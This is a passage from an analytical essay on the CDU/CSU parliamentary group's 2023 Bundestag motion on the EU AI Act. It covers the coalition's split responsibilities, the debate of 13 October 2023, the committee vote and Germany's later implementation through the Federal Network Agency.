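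The group was right about the split but overstated the digital ministry's role, since speaking at ministers' meetings is only part of negotiating a law. The SPD ran none of the three ministries. Robert Habeck of the Greens headed the economy ministry, and the FDP's Marco Buschmann and Volker Wissing headed the justice and digital ministries.

The questions that the government left open are better evidence for the group's case. The government gave one joint reply to 14 of the 38 questions, including those on the definition of AI, the high-risk class, recruitment and biometrics. It said that the Czech government had asked for comments in July and that Germany was still agreeing on its position. The Czech text was only weeks old, but the Commission's draft had been public for more than 16 months.

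The government stated its general position by quoting the coalition agreement, in which the three parties supported the AI Act and a risk-based approach but also promised to avoid advance regulation that holds back innovation. Because the Act's conformity assessment is a form of advance regulation, each party could find support for its own view in this wording.

### A yes with further wishes

The Council adopted its position unanimously in December 2022. Germany voted for it and added a statement that the text could still be improved. A vote with a statement counts as a full vote in favour, and governments can use such statements to announce what they will ask for next, but the CDU/CSU group called Germany's vote only limited approval. In August 2023 the Bundesregierung (2023) told the Left Party that it based its trilogue line on both the Council's position and the German statement.

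The statement also covered biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Germany did not want EU law to rule out its use on recorded material, such as evidence police examine after a crime. The Left Party asked how this fitted the coalition agreement. The government answered that the agreement rejected biometric recording only for surveillance.

The statement came too early to help much on generative AI, which dominated the debate in 2023. By August, two months into the trilogue, the government had decided that foundation models should not count as high-risk, because a model has no specific purpose. But it was still examining what to require of generative AI, and it had not agreed whether developers should disclose copyrighted training data or whether the Act should ban emotion recognition.

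The group's charge is most convincing here. But it did not name, in the motion or the later debate, any provision that Germany failed to get because of the infighting. In November 2023 Germany also had enough influence, with France and Italy, to push the Commission towards weaker rules for foundation models.

### The debate of 13 October 2023

Four CDU/CSU members spoke in the plenary debate on the motion. Ronja Kemmer, who opened the debate, called the government's record very disappointing. The Deutscher Bundestag's verbatim record, *Stenografischer Bericht* (2023), shows that she accused the government of missing deadlines and being largely absent from the negotiating table, but she gave no example of either. She also said that well-known AI companies were threatening to leave if the Act went too far.

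Nadine Schön complained that her group had been trying for months to find out who in the government was negotiating what, and with what aim. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP called out that it was obviously the digital ministry, and Kemmer replied that the economy ministry saw this differently. Petra Sitte of the Left Party wanted stricter rules, but like the critics who wanted a looser law, she found the government's position opaque.

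Tobias Bacherle of the Greens replied that anyone could read the German position in the December statement. The statement covered the position on biometrics but not on foundation models. Two junior ministers stated a position on those models during the debate. Michael Theurer (FDP), from the digital ministry, wanted self-regulation for the models and risk-based rules for general-purpose AI systems. Franziska Brantner (Greens), from the economy ministry, admitted that one could almost speak of three lead ministries. Her position was much the same as Theurer's, except that she called the self-regulation "binding". Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU was therefore wrong to say later that the government had told parliament nothing.

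Still, the coalition did not sound united. Parsa Marvi of the SPD attacked the CDU/CSU motion for calling for wider research exemptions, no copyright rules in the Act and fewer environmental requirements. Theurer then said that some points in the motion guided the government's approach. Schön asked which view was the coalition's. Holger Becker, also of the SPD, later said that the CDU/CSU group's demands did not really differ from the government's position.

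Brandl's own explanation was that Habeck and Buschmann had a say in the matter but kept quiet. He considered the views Wissing expressed in newspaper interviews sensible, but said Wissing had no say. This explanation fits the official division of responsibilities better than the motion's account.

Thomas Jarzombek spoke mostly about money. He said the government was cutting federal AI funding by more than 20 percent and had placed no large order with a German AI start-up, unlike Baden-Württemberg, which had placed one with Aleph Alpha. On regulation, he recalled the promise that strict European data protection rules would produce global champions, and said he could not see any in cloud computing.

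The coalition defended the risk-based approach. Tabea Rößner of the Greens argued that it would also cover future technologies because it was not tied to one particular technology. Even the large technology companies pointed to the risks of AI, she said, so demands for deregulation were "anachronistic". Kemmer objected that her group wanted the right regulation. When Marvi remarked that the CDU/CSU's own members of the European Parliament did not question the law in principle, Schön called out that her group didn't either. Rößner's criticism may fit some of the CDU/CSU's demands, but the group did want a risk-based law.

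Armand Zorn of the SPD had a better argument. He pointed out that CDU and CSU members of the European Parliament had voted for the text that their colleagues in Berlin were now attacking. Brandl answered that those members agreed with his group but had to compromise. That is plausible, but a three-party government could say the same. But Zorn was wrong to claim that the motion contained no proposal on generative AI, since the group had made four demands about foundation models.

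### What the CDU/CSU did in office

Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked why the CDU/CSU had not acted on its ideas on AI when it had the chance. Kemmer interjected that the EU was only now negotiating the Act.

Her answer omits that Angela Merkel's government of CDU/CSU and SPD took no position on the draft, although it stayed in office for more than seven months after the Commission proposed the law. The Ampel government later explained that its predecessor had left this to the next government because of the 2021 election.

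The omission may not have mattered much, because the Council was still far from a decision and a position adopted just before an election might not have lasted. The omission is also a poor argument for the Ampel, because the SPD had sat in the same cabinet.

Benkstein's other question was more awkward for the group. She asked who had for years resisted a lead ministry for digital affairs. Such a ministry might have prevented the split the group was now complaining about. Merz's government created a digital ministry in 2025.

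Funke-Kaiser referred to 2018, when OpenAI presented its first generative language model, GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters (the values a model learns in training). The CDU-led government published its AI strategy that year without mentioning generative AI. According to Funke-Kaiser, the strategy's 2020 update did not mention it either, although GPT-3 appeared that year with 175 billion parameters. Jarzombek replied that the strategy had been open to all technologies and had not described each one. Kemmer asked where the FDP's motions on the subject had been.

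Nobody disputed Funke-Kaiser's description of the strategies. But the Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for such models either, so the CDU/CSU was not alone in missing them. The CDU/CSU's record in 2018 is also weak evidence of how well the Ampel negotiated in 2023.

### The committee's rejection and Germany's approval

Brandl presented the motion to the digital committee on 15 November 2023 and asked how the government wanted to regulate foundation models. According to the Bundestag minutes, Anna Christmann of the economy ministry said that the government wanted transparency rules for their development and that there was agreement on having such rules. Three days later, Germany, France and Italy circulated their paper against statutory rules. The two positions are compatible if a code of conduct counts as a transparency rule, but her answer gave the committee little indication of this.

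The committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. The SPD, Greens, FDP and Left Party voted against it, the CDU/CSU voted for it and the AfD abstained. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) gives each group's reasons:

- The SPD thought that the motion did not go far enough, an odd objection after Marvi's speech in October.
- The Greens and the FDP both missed safeguards on biometric recognition, and the FDP otherwise considered many of the points important.
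- The Left Party objected to taking software for job advertisements off the high-risk list, because such systems had already shown risks of discrimination in practice.
- The AfD agreed with several demands but found many others too abstract.

The committee recorded the votes by group, so its report does not show whether Biadacz took part. The trilogue negotiations, which the group had wanted to influence, ended a few weeks later.

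Germany's approval of the result was uncertain until shortly before the vote. On 26 January 2024 the KI Bundesverband (2024) said it was somewhat surprised by the dispute. It still disliked the Act's definition of AI, but asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage. The European elections and the formation of a new Commission could delay the law, which might leave companies that wanted to use AI in their products facing months of uncertainty.

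The government announced that it would agree, and the member states voted on 2 February. Marvi and Zorn (2024), two of the coalition's own experts on the Act, welcomed the decision with relief in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*. Their relief is better evidence of disunity than the statement of December 2022.

### One authority for Germany

In its 2023 motion, the group also said that once the Act was passed, Germany must not put its companies at a disadvantage by splitting supervision among many bodies or interpreting the Act too strictly. The group cited data protection as a warning. Germany has a federal data protection commissioner and separate authorities in the 16 states, which can interpret the same law differently.

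The group also opposed large new authorities in Brussels. Brantner objected in the October debate that without a strong European authority, national ones would interpret the law differently, and Rößner repeated the objection in committee. The objection is fair as it applies to enforcement across the EU, although common guidelines and court rulings can reduce the differences. It does not affect the demand for a single authority within Germany.

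The group had asked as early as August 2022 about a possible role for the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates networks such as telecommunications and electricity. The Ampel government replied that it could assign the tasks only once the duties in the Act were final, and it gave the Left Party the same answer a year later. At the hearing in May 2024, Kemmer was still asking which authority should monitor the market and where its staff would come from.

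The Bundestag settled the first question in June 2026, when the governing CDU/CSU and SPD passed the implementing law, which made the Federal Network Agency the central authority. The law then went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states. The AI Act had given member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, so Germany was about ten months late. The early election of 2025 explains some of the delay, but a CDU-led government had also missed a deadline.

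A Stuttgart software firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants, for example, can now deal with one agency for the whole country, as the group wanted. A manufacturer of medical devices may still face several authorities, because the Act normally assigns supervision of AI in such products to the bodies that already monitor them, and in Germany many of these belong to the states.

It is too early to tell whether German supervision will be stricter than elsewhere, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. That will depend partly on staffing, which Kemmer was right to ask about. On 10 June 2026 the digital committee voted on a motion to create the posts the agency needed to do its job properly and fill them promptly once the law took effect. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against it, the Greens voted for it and the Left Party abstained (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).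 Governing parties in Germany usually vote down opposition motions, so this does not prove that they opposed the posts themselves.

The same three groups rejected a motion against loosening the AI Act at EU level, according to another Bundestag report. The Greens and the Left Party supported the motion. This was a change for the SPD from 2023, when Marvi and Zorn had defended the Act against the CDU/CSU's demands.

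No individual vote by Biadacz on the implementing law is known. The Bundestag usually votes by a show of hands and records only how the groups voted.
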